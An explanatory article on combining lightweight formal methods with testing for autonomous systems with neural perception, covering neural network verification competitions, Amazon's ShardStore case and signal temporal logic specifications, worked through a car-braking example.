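# Lightweight formal methods alongside testing for autonomous systems with neural components

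## What are lightweight formal methods?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system should do and checking, usually with software, that it does so. Lightweight formal methods use these techniques selectively. Engineers pick the few requirements whose violation would matter most, write them in an exact notation, analyse them automatically, and leave the rest of the system to ordinary testing and review. The idea comes from general software engineering in the 1990s. Researchers now apply it to cars, aircraft and robots that depend on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data and is encoded in large tables of numerical weights.

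### An autonomous system as a loop

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) defines an autonomous system as one whose software makes decisions without needing a human in control. Such a system runs in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides this loop into four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, turns the actual state of the vehicle and its surroundings into an image. A perception component turns the image into an estimate of that state. A controller turns the estimate into a command, such as "brake". The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the command into a new actual state, which the sensor captures in its next image. The controller receives only the estimate, not the actual state.

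A neural component is any part of this loop whose behaviour comes from training on data. Neural components usually handle perception, because nobody knows how to write rules that find a pedestrian in an array of pixels. Some systems also use a neural network as the controller. Luckcuck recommends limiting learned components to perception and writing the high-level decisions as explicit logical rules, which people and tools can inspect.

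One example will serve throughout. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. A camera network estimates the gap between the two, and a simple controller orders full braking when the estimated gap falls to the distance the car needs to stop. The car takes 0.3 s to react and then slows at 8 m/s², so that distance has two parts:

- reaction: 20 × 0.3 = 6 m
- braking: 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m

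The car needs 31 m to stop. If the estimate is exact, it stops just at the obstacle, so a real design would add a safety margin. If the network overestimates the distance by 5 m, the controller orders braking when the estimate is 31 m but the true gap is 26 m. The car travels 6 m during the reaction time, which leaves 20 m for braking that needs 25 m. It hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the controller followed its rule correctly.

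### Specification, testing and full verification

A specification is a requirement that a program can check, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. For example, no program can check "the car must drive safely", so a specification might instead say "the gap between car and obstacle is always greater than zero", which a program can check given a record of the gap over time. For requirements that involve time limits, engineers generally use a temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a given number of seconds.

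Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system should have. The answer is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. The environment model is easy to overlook because its assumptions can seem so natural. In the example, it assumes that the obstacle does not move, the reaction never takes longer than 0.3 s, and the road always allows braking at 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop, and a correct proof about the dry road does not apply. Luckcuck calls the difference between such models and the world the reality gap, and considers it arguably the largest external difficulty in verifying autonomous systems.

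Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and observing what happens. Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist, described its classic limitation in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*). A thousand successful stops don't prove that the car will stop on the next approach. Full verification would prove that the complete system meets its specification in every situation the environment model allows. Nobody can currently produce such a proof for a car that steers by camera, largely because perception networks are very large and the conditions around the vehicle change in ways that are hard to quantify, as Păsăreanu (2025) notes in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*.

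### Four ways of being partial

The argument for stopping short of full verification predates today's neural networks. In *Lightweight formal methods*, Jackson and Wing (1996) made this argument for everyday software because of the cost. In their experience, proving a program correct usually cost ten times as much as specifying it, and projects often couldn't afford even the specification. They partly blamed formal methods researchers, who they said had reduced the benefits by urging engineers to formalise everything in very expressive languages. Jackson and Wing proposed to economise in four places.

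**Language.** No tool can fully analyse a notation that can express any piece of mathematics. Jackson and Wing wanted languages to be somewhat less expressive so that a program could analyse them. The standard example is Alloy, a modelling language that Jackson later developed. *A Micromodularity Mechanism* (2001) presents Alloy as the result of a search for an unusually small and simple language that a tool can analyse with no human guidance.

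**Modelling.** Nobody can formalise everything about a large system, so engineers have to decide which details are worth the effort. Jackson and Wing saw no point in starting a specification before its writers know what it is for, which risks it should reduce, and where it will fall short. *Towards Classification of Lightweight Formal Methods* (Zamansky, Spichkova and colleagues, 2018) cites a project whose engineers used the checking tool SPIN and modelled only the components for which they had already identified security requirements. For the car, a model of the braking manoeuvre needs speed, gap, reaction time and deceleration, but not the gearbox.

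**Analysis.** If a specification language is expressive enough, no program can find every error in every specification without ever raising a false alarm. Given this limit, Jackson and Wing preferred to give up the ability to prove correctness. They reasoned that most specifications contain errors, so a tool that finds errors dependably is worth more than one that can certify the rare specification without any. Alloy's analyser takes this approach by letting the user limit the number of objects and searching for a counterexample within that limit. If it finds none, a counterexample may still exist with more objects.

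**Composition.** A large system needs several partial specifications, written by different people about different aspects, and somebody has to check that they agree. In the car, suppose the camera team promises an estimate within 0.15 s of each image, the controller team promises a command within 0.05 s, and the brake team promises full braking within 0.15 s of the command. Each figure looks reasonable, but together they add up to 0.35 s. The car covers 7 m in that time before it slows, so its stopping distance is 32 m, not the 31 m everybody had counted on. Jackson and Wing acknowledged that how to combine such views was not well understood, and that specification languages gave little support for it.

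The label has since become rather loose. Zamansky and colleagues looked at fourteen papers with "lightweight formal methods" in the title and found no common meaning. Seven used Alloy, and it seemed common to call a method lightweight just because it did. They think people choose these methods for their cost-effectiveness, and that partiality is only a symptom. They add that a more partial method saves time and expert labour but tends to improve the product less.

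### Is this only testing under another name?

A partial analysis can miss errors, so critics concluded that the lightweight approach gives up the one thing that distinguished formal methods from testing. Jackson and Wing accepted the premise but argued that people complain about the wrong weakness of testing. In their view, the real problem is that when there are bugs to find, testing "fails to show their presence". Conventional tests sample a tiny proportion of the possible cases. A model checker, a program that works through all the states a model can reach, may cover an enormous number of cases and so finds bugs far more reliably.

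The car example has 27,060 combinations if speed runs from 0.5 to 30 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s, error in the estimated gap from −5 to +5 m in steps of 1 m, and reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 s in steps of 0.01 s. A computer can do the braking calculation for all of them in a moment, including the collision at 20 m/s with a 5 m overestimate. An engineer who writes fifty test drives by hand could well leave that case out, particularly if all fifty use a correct estimate.

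The reply is sound but limited to models. The exhaustive search establishes that a 5 m overestimate would cause a collision. Whether the camera network ever makes such an error, and in what light or weather, depends on the real network and road and can't be learned from the 27,060 cases. The reply also fits some lightweight methods better than others, since many of them run the real program on random inputs and are not exhaustive. Where those methods beat ordinary testing, it must be because they run more cases and have an exact statement of the right answer for each. Amazon's experience is the best-documented example of this.

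### Amazon's storage node

Amazon S3 stores customers' files over the internet on machines called storage nodes, whose software saves each piece of data under a key and returns it when a client asks for that key. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe how they checked ShardStore, a new program for these nodes. ShardStore had over 40,000 lines of code and already held hundreds of petabytes of customer data, and a full-time team kept changing it. Bornholt and colleagues considered full verification impractical for a storage system of this scale and complexity, and accepted weaker guarantees in return for methods that ordinary engineers could use.

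They cared most about durability, the requirement that the store lose or change data only when a client's request allows it. To define this precisely, they wrote a reference model for each component, a second program with the same interface but much simpler internals. For example, the real index, which records where each piece of data is on the disk, uses a complex structure called a log-structured merge tree. Its reference model is a hash map, a lookup table that comes with the programming language. The reference models total 450 lines, compared with 44,048 for the implementation. The specification then only has to require that the model and implementation hold the same values under the same keys after every operation.

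To compare the two, a test program draws a random sequence of operations from a fixed list, which includes putting and getting data as well as housekeeping such as reclaiming disk space or rebooting. The program applies each operation to both versions, compares the answers, and then compares the contents. Housekeeping does nothing to a hash map, so if reclaiming disk space changes what the real index holds, the program has found a fault. The team routinely ran tens of millions of sequences before each deployment. Keys chosen purely at random would almost never match ones already in the store, which would waste most sequences, so the program favours keys that earlier steps had put in. When a sequence fails, a tool automatically shortens it to make debugging easier. It cut one failing sequence from 61 operations to 6.

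A power failure may legitimately lose data that had not yet reached the disk, so strict equality is too strong a requirement for crashes. The team instead required that whatever the store had reported as safely written be readable afterwards. To test operations that overlap in time, they ran the code under many orderings of its steps, covering all orderings for small, critical pieces and a random selection for larger tests.

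These checks stopped 16 faults before they reached customers: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving overlapping operations. One of the crash faults occurred only when a record was just long enough to spill onto a second page of the disk, a crash lost only that second page, and the last bytes of a random identifier happened to match a marker that the software uses to recognise the start of a record. Someone writing tests by hand would be very unlikely to include that combination. Two of the 16 faults were mistakes in the reference models, so the checks led to corrections in the specification as well as the program.

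Bornholt and colleagues are frank about what they left open:

- They did not check crashes during overlapping operations, having found no effective automatic way to do it. Each case has its own specification, and the combination falls between the two, which is the composition problem again.
- They did not test what happens when memory or disk space runs out, because they had no exact statement of which failures would then be acceptable.
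- They left availability and performance to Amazon's existing tests, and had no complete reference model for some administrative operations.

They did prove one property: the code that reads stored bytes back into memory cannot crash on any byte sequence up to a certain length. The random tests also missed at least one fault that they should have found. A human reviewer noticed it in code that runs only when a requested item is not in the cache. Every test used a cache so large that this almost never happened.

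Two specialists worked for nine months and a third for three. The models and checks came to 20% of the size of the implementation, compared with a reported three to ten times for fully verified storage systems. The company itself counted the sixteen faults, and nobody spent the same months on better conventional tests to see how many those would have caught. The case is good evidence that the approach finds serious faults in working software with modest effort, but weaker evidence of how much it adds to conventional testing.

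### A camera network has no hash map

The comparison at Amazon depends on being able to write a short program that gives the right answer to every request. The equivalent for the camera network would be a short program that takes any image and returns the true distance to the obstacle. If engineers could write that program, they would install it in the car instead of the network. They do collect images for which a laser rangefinder has measured the true distance, but this gives them the right answer only for those images.

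Researchers have said for years that perception is hard to specify formally. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still list the correctness of a computer vision pipeline among the things for which specification languages need to be developed. They expect that some requirements will have to be about reliability with a certain probability on data similar to the training data. The inputs are also hard to define. ShardStore's tests could draw on a fixed list of operations, but Seshia and colleagues observe that for a car in city traffic, it may be impossible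 even to name all the variables that matter.

They advise specifying the system as a whole instead, or at least some larger part of it that has a clear job. For example, the requirement "the gap is always greater than zero" can be stated without referring to images or the network. In a simulator, where the position of every object is known, a program can immediately check whether a run satisfies it. On the road, the car doesn't know the true gap, so a monitor that checks the requirement during a drive may have to use the same doubtful estimate as the controller.

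There is still little practice to learn from. Azaiez and colleagues found 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to autonomous robots, but the methods covered a machine-learned component in only 31 of them. Luckcuck suggests applying formal methods to the most critical components when those components are amenable to them. In the car, the braking rule is amenable because it is one line of arithmetic that is easy to verify, but its safety depends on a number from the camera network, which is critical and less amenable.

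## Why not verify the whole system, neural network included?

After the braking rule, the natural next step is to verify properties of the camera network too. Tools for this have improved quickly. In 2017 the best could handle networks with a few hundred units, and by 2026 they could prove or disprove properties of networks with millions of weights. This is still far from a proof about a car that steers by camera, and a faster tool would remove only some of the obstacles.

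### Running a set of inputs through a network

A test runs a network on one input, while symbolic analysis covers a set of inputs at once. The user describes the set with inequalities, such as "x lies between −1 and 1", and states what the output must satisfy. The tool then proves that every input in the set gives an acceptable output, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

The tool works from the network's formula. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A unit is called active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative.

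The cheapest analysis tracks only the smallest and largest value each unit can take. Consider a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The true output is always 0, because the network subtracts a number from itself. Intervals give a different answer:

- x lies in [−1, 1], so each ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1.
- The largest possible difference is 1 − 0 = 1.

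The analysis therefore reports that y lies in [−1, 1]. This is true but too loose, because the method ignores that both terms come from the same x. Intervals can't prove a requirement that y stays between −0.6 and 0.6, even though it holds. Each layer of a deep network can loosen the bounds further, until they are useless.

Better tools bound each unit by straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same reasoning at least −1/2. This halves the range, which is enough to prove the requirement. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but 1/2 gives the tightest result here. In larger networks, the tools search for good slopes automatically.

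### Splitting into cases

To get the exact answer, a tool has to consider the active and inactive cases separately. If x is at least 0, both terms equal x, so y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both terms equal 0, so y is again 0. In each case the network is a linear formula, which computers handle quickly.

Verifying the neural network is difficult because there can be too many cases to check. A unit is undecided if its sum could be positive for some of the given inputs and negative for others. With k undecided units, there are up to 2^k cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 units give up to about 2 × 10^90.

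Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find one or rule one out, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrates why. It uses small networks converted from logic puzzles, so that a puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network's output reach 1. A tool that could always quickly determine whether such an input exists could therefore quickly determine whether any of these puzzles has a solution.

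Verification need not take as long in practice as it does in the worst case. Katz and colleagues built a solver that delays splitting ReLUs into cases for as long as possible, and splits them only occasionally. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. In their experiments, many units could be ignored, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

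They tried the solver on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example a single layer of 10 to 20 units. The solver proved, for instance, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write down these real safety requirements because the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and course, whereas the inputs to a camera network are pixels.

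Today's leading tools combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample by starting from some inputs and adjusting them step by step towards a violation.
2. Compute bounds for the whole set of inputs, and stop if they prove the property.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by fixing an undecided unit as active or inactive or by halving the range of an input. Then compute new bounds for each part, which are usually tighter.
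4. Repeat for the parts that remain open, until the tool has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

One entry in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, deliberately omits the splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for the winner. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Still, the results suggest that simple methods find most of the errors that any tool finds, and that more complex methods are mainly useful for proving that there are no errors.

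### How far the tools have got

VNN-COMP, the main competition for these tools, is held every year. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related problems are grouped into benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as regular if at least half of the participants vote for it. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered and one withdrew, and that the organisers used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

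The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%, where "settled" means that it found either a proof or a valid counterexample. The results vary a good deal by benchmark:

| Benchmark (2026) | Networks | Property | Average time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | Correct advice to the aircraft in a given region | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
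| safeNLP | 4,000 weights, 30 inputs | Same class for reworded sentences | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights, 5,376 inputs | Same object label after a tiny camera movement | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| cGAN | 0.5 to 68 million weights, 5 inputs | Correct distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, 3,072 inputs | Same image label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
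| Challenging Certified Training | Six seven-layer image networks | Same image label after small pixel changes | 6 min | 38 of 60 |

The original ACAS Xu runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas three tools now settle every problem, taking at most two minutes on each. The overall 94% measures progress on a chosen set of problems and can't be read as the chance of verifying a new network. Almost a third of the regular problems come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, while the designers of some image benchmarks removed the problems that a simple method could already solve.

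The image problems mostly concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. A typical problem is to determine whether the label stays the same when each pixel may become slightly lighter or darker. A proof that it does covers only images very close to the original. The camera movements in MetaRoom are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the car travels in half a microsecond at 20 m/s.

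A locally robust network can also be wrong. Suppose the camera network estimates a gap of 31 m when the true gap is 26 m, as in the earlier collision. A robustness proof would show that the estimate stays close to 31 m when the pixels change slightly. The proof helps only if someone has measured the true gap for that image, and almost every image the camera captures on the road will be new.

The cGAN benchmark comes closest to the example. One network generates a picture of a vehicle from a given distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A verification tool must show that the estimate stays close to the given distance. The best tools proved this in 8 of the 21 problems and found violations in 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, at 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and these may not resemble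 real roads.

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how these networks compare with perception networks in use. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its problems change only one pixel, and the cGAN networks have only five inputs. Problems become hard when many inputs vary at once and leave many units undecided. A colour frame from a modest 1280 × 720 camera contains about 2.8 million numbers, 900 times as many as a CIFAR-100 image. The competition's YOLO benchmark is based on a well-known object detector, but its designers replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and used images of 52 × 52 pixels. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have about 70,000 weights in two or three layers and label roughly 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The standard "base" version of that design has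 86 million weights.

### Putting the network back in the loop

To prove that the car stops, a tool has to analyze the whole control loop, not just the network. It starts with a range of initial positions and speeds, works out every command the network could give, and then every state the car could reach before the next command. It repeats this for each control period. The bounds at each step include some states that can't occur, and the next step starts from all of them, so the overestimate can grow over time.

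*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for this task. Four tools took part in 2026, on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The networks are small controllers. Several have a few layers of 20 to 64 units, and the largest include one with a single layer of 500 units and one with two layers of 256.

One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control. A car at about 30 m/s follows another that starts 79 to 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s and then brakes. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 units, and it gives a command every tenth of a second. For 5 seconds the car has to keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times its own speed, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. One of the tools, CORA, took 3.2 seconds to prove that it does. But the network receives the exact distance and speeds as numbers. If those numbers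 came from a camera, the proof would hold only as long as they were correct.

The 12 benchmarks contained 23 problems, because some include several controllers or starting conditions. CORA proved 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 open. One of the open problems was a 40-second spacecraft docking manoeuvre. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew uncontrollably. An open result like this gives very little information about whether the spacecraft is safe.

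Some of the successes also cover less than the original problem, because they rely on reasonable simplifications that change the system being verified. CORA proved the cart-pole balancing benchmark only after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original size, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states. In an aircraft benchmark, the pilot may respond to the advice with any of several accelerations. CORA checked only two fixed strategies, as the rules allow: always choosing the middle acceleration, or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Another tool, immrax, treats the network as if it responded continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

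### Which obstacles would a faster tool remove?

Seshia and colleagues list five challenges for what they call Verified AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building powerful enough computational engines, and designing systems to be correct from the start. The competitions show the clearest progress on scale, which is part of the fourth challenge.

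Even with a tool that could answer any question about any network in a second, somebody would still have to specify which images the car's network may receive and how the world behaves. Seshia and colleagues describe problems with models of the world that allow too much and with those that allow too little. Engineers usually handle an unknown environment by allowing it to do more than it really can. That works for a computer chip, whose connections to the outside are well defined, but in city traffic it is likely to produce too many false alarms to be useful. For example, the tool will always find a collision if the model lets the obstacle jump 10 m towards the car at any moment, but a proof that assumes the obstacle never moves doesn't cover one that rolls. People are especially hard to model, because their behaviour varies and a model learned from data is only as good as the data.

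They suggest looking for assumptions that guarantee safety and that the system can check while it runs. For the car, one assumption might be that the road allows braking at 8 m/s². They had found such assumptions automatically in simple cases, but thought practical use needed more research. The second challenge, specification, has the same effect as a missing environment model, because without an exact definition of "pedestrian" even a perfect tool has no property to prove.

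Computer arithmetic is another problem, because many proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 gives 10,000,000, and adding 0.4 again changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 10,000,001. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders. In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because the outputs differed. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of a millionth. One tool had 55 incorrect answers in one set and 437 in the other.

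For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and tightened the rules for counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases can still depend on details of the computation. This is mainly a risk for properties that hold only narrowly. If engineers prove that the car's estimate is accurate to within 0.9 m when they need 1 m, rounding error is unlikely to exceed the 0.1 m margin.

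The verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or without a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Another tool had 955, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug. The organisers catch a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds one. Some benchmarks address this by hiding known counterexamples in the problems. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

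Retraining is the third challenge on Seshia and colleagues' list. A proof applies only to one particular set of weights, so it no longer holds if the manufacturer collects new images and trains the network again. A faster tool would help a great deal, since verification has to start again after each update. For each of the six networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, the designer checked 10,000 images. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were unfinished at the limit of 1,000 seconds, and those alone account for about five weeks of computing time.

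A designer can instead train a network to be easier to verify, which is part of the fifth challenge. In one navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained this way. Image networks trained to be easier to verify can be less accurate. In one comparison, two networks of the same design were trained on the same kind of images, one to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value and the other up to 8/255. The first labels 84% of unaltered images correctly, and for 66% of images there is a proof that the label stays correct. For the second, the figures are 57% and 35%. A car maker is unlikely to accept a camera network that mislabels so many images, even if it comes with proofs for others.

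### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers favour verifying the whole system despite the difficulty. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that very capable AI systems could do so much harm that testing is not enough, because tests can miss the one situation that matters. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. Dalrymple's co-authors include Seshia and Jeannette Wing, who joined Jackson in arguing for lightweight methods in the 1990s. Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, pursues a similar plan and aims to have AI systems help write the models and proofs.

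The proposal is more modest than its title suggests. The guarantee holds only relative to the model of the world, and it may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm. It also doesn't require analysing every weight of a giant network, because a proof could cover a simpler controller that the AI helped design, or a single plan before anyone carries it out.

Andrew Dickson answered the case for proof later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, such as computer programs. But he argues that the worst threats from AI involve the physical world, including biology and human behaviour. He says nobody has accurate and complete enough models of that world, or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use them. This is the environment modelling challenge again, on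 a much larger scale than modelling a road.

The competitions support the view that proof can quickly become easier, and that AI can help make it so. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, settled 3,108 regular problems to the winner's 3,164, and its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. But the organisers supplied every network together with an exact property, so the results don't show whether AI would be equally good at deciding what to prove or at building a faithful model of the world.

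Advocates and critics of full verification disagree mainly about whether the environment can be modelled well enough, and the answer probably depends on the domain. A model of a car braking on a dry road needs only a few numbers, which engineers can measure. A model of everything a camera may see on that road is much harder to build, and a model of how society responds to an advanced AI system is harder still. The case for full proof is therefore strongest where the environment is narrow, and a neural network processing camera images on a public road is currently well outside that range.

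## What can be specified about a system that perceives through a neural network?

A car violates the requirement "the gap is always greater than zero" only by hitting the obstacle. Engineers also want to specify what the car should do earlier, such as brake in time, and these requirements involve quantities and deadlines. They usually write them in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004.

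### Signal temporal logic

STL describes signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as gap, speed or braking. Its smallest formulas are predicates, comparisons such as "gap < 31 m" that are true or false at each moment. "Not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" combine predicates, and three operators refer to time:

- "always A" over an interval requires A at every moment in it
- "eventually A" requires A at one or more moments in it
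- "A until B" requires B at some moment in the interval, and A at every moment before that

"Always" and "eventually" are shorthand for formulas that use "until". *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on translating English into STL, defines "eventually B" as "true until B" and "always A" as "not eventually not A".

For the car, let braking be a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the full 8 m/s². One requirement might be: whenever the gap is below 31 m, braking reaches 0.8 within 0.2 s. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the formula is

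G ( gap < 31 → F[0, 0.2] braking ≥ 0.8 )

The G has no interval, so it covers the whole recording.

### Measuring how close a run came

A yes or no treats a car that brakes slightly late the same as one that never brakes. The margin is a number that is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The literature calls it robustness, although it has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network. Each part of a formula has its own rule:

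| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not A | margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| if A then B | same as "not A, or B" |
| always A | the smallest margin of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A in the interval |

The rules compare margins with each other, so metres and braking fractions need a common scale. Here, dividing the gap by 10 m makes 1 m equivalent to a tenth of full braking. The next table applies the rules to samples taken 0.1 s apart. "Condition" is the margin of "the gap is not below 31 m", and "response" is the highest braking value in the next 0.2 s, minus 0.8.

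| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Braking | Condition | Response | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 36 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 0.6 | | | |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0.9 | | | |

The last two samples have no result because their 0.2 s windows run past the end of the recording. The smallest value over the first four is 0.1, so the car satisfies the requirement by that margin.

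If the same braking comes one sample later, the values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6. At 0.3 s the gap is 30 m, and the highest braking value in the next 0.2 s is 0.6. The condition gives −0.1 and the response gives −0.2. The larger of these, −0.1, is also the margin of the whole run. Because it is negative, the car violates the requirement.

That −0.1 comes from the gap, not the brakes. If the gap had been 1 m larger, the requirement would not yet have applied. The margin measures the easiest way to satisfy the formula, which may not be the repair an engineer has in mind. It also depends on the scale. If 1 m counted as 1 instead of 0.1, the late run would have a margin of −0.2. The scale never changes the sign, but it affects programs that search for violations by looking for low margins.

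### No formula over pixels defines a pedestrian

A definition of "pedestrian" for the camera network would have to be a condition on pixel values. The condition must hold for an adult in a raincoat at night and for a child half hidden by a van, but not for a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter. Nobody knows such a condition, even for something as simple as a handwritten digit.

Even a network's output is awkward to describe in signal temporal logic (STL). For each camera frame, an object detector produces a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence and a bounding box, and the length of the list varies between frames. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, point out that STL can handle a fixed number of objects if each has its own signals, but not an arbitrary number per frame. STL also can't compare objects in different frames.

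Engineers therefore specify something related to correct perception, and there are three main substitutes.

#### Requirements on the whole system

*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) requires an emergency braking system to always keep the distance between the car and any object above a chosen minimum. This requirement avoids having to define a car, and it also separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. Researchers found several images that the image classifier Inception-v3 got wrong. One of these errors did not matter to the braking system, while another was a real hazard.

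The requirement doesn't state what each component must do. If the car hits the obstacle, the formula can't show whether the network, the controller or the brakes failed. It also gives a camera supplier no specification to build to. In an example from *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022), a manufacturer and supplier need to settle whether the classifier must recognise everything within range of the lidar, a laser distance sensor, or only objects above a certain size in pixels.

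#### Consistency over time and space

Some perception errors show up as contradictions between frames. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that several sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path. They propose requiring the system to classify each new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. A detector they ran on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, violates this requirement within three frames by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian.

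Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) can express this rule. It adds the phrase "for every object in this frame", refers to an object's class and confidence, and can store the time of one frame for comparison with later ones. It can't describe where objects are, so its successors, including the spatio-temporal perception logic of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, add the area, overlap and distance of bounding boxes. They can be used to require that objects don't jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point.

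Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote two such checks for a detector and a tracker, a program that recognises the same object from frame to frame:

- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. A box 100 pixels wide that jumps 80 pixels sideways overlaps by only 20% and fails.

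Neither check requires a record of what was really on the road, so both are easy to apply to large recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues even used their logic to find mismatches in the labels that come with KITTI. But a detector's output can pass both checks and still be wrong. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, she isn't on any list, so a rule about "every object" doesn't cover her. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state that they assume the detector always detects objects, which keeps their formulas short. The first check can also raise a false alarm when the detector recognises a pedestrian as soon as she steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image.

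#### Local robustness

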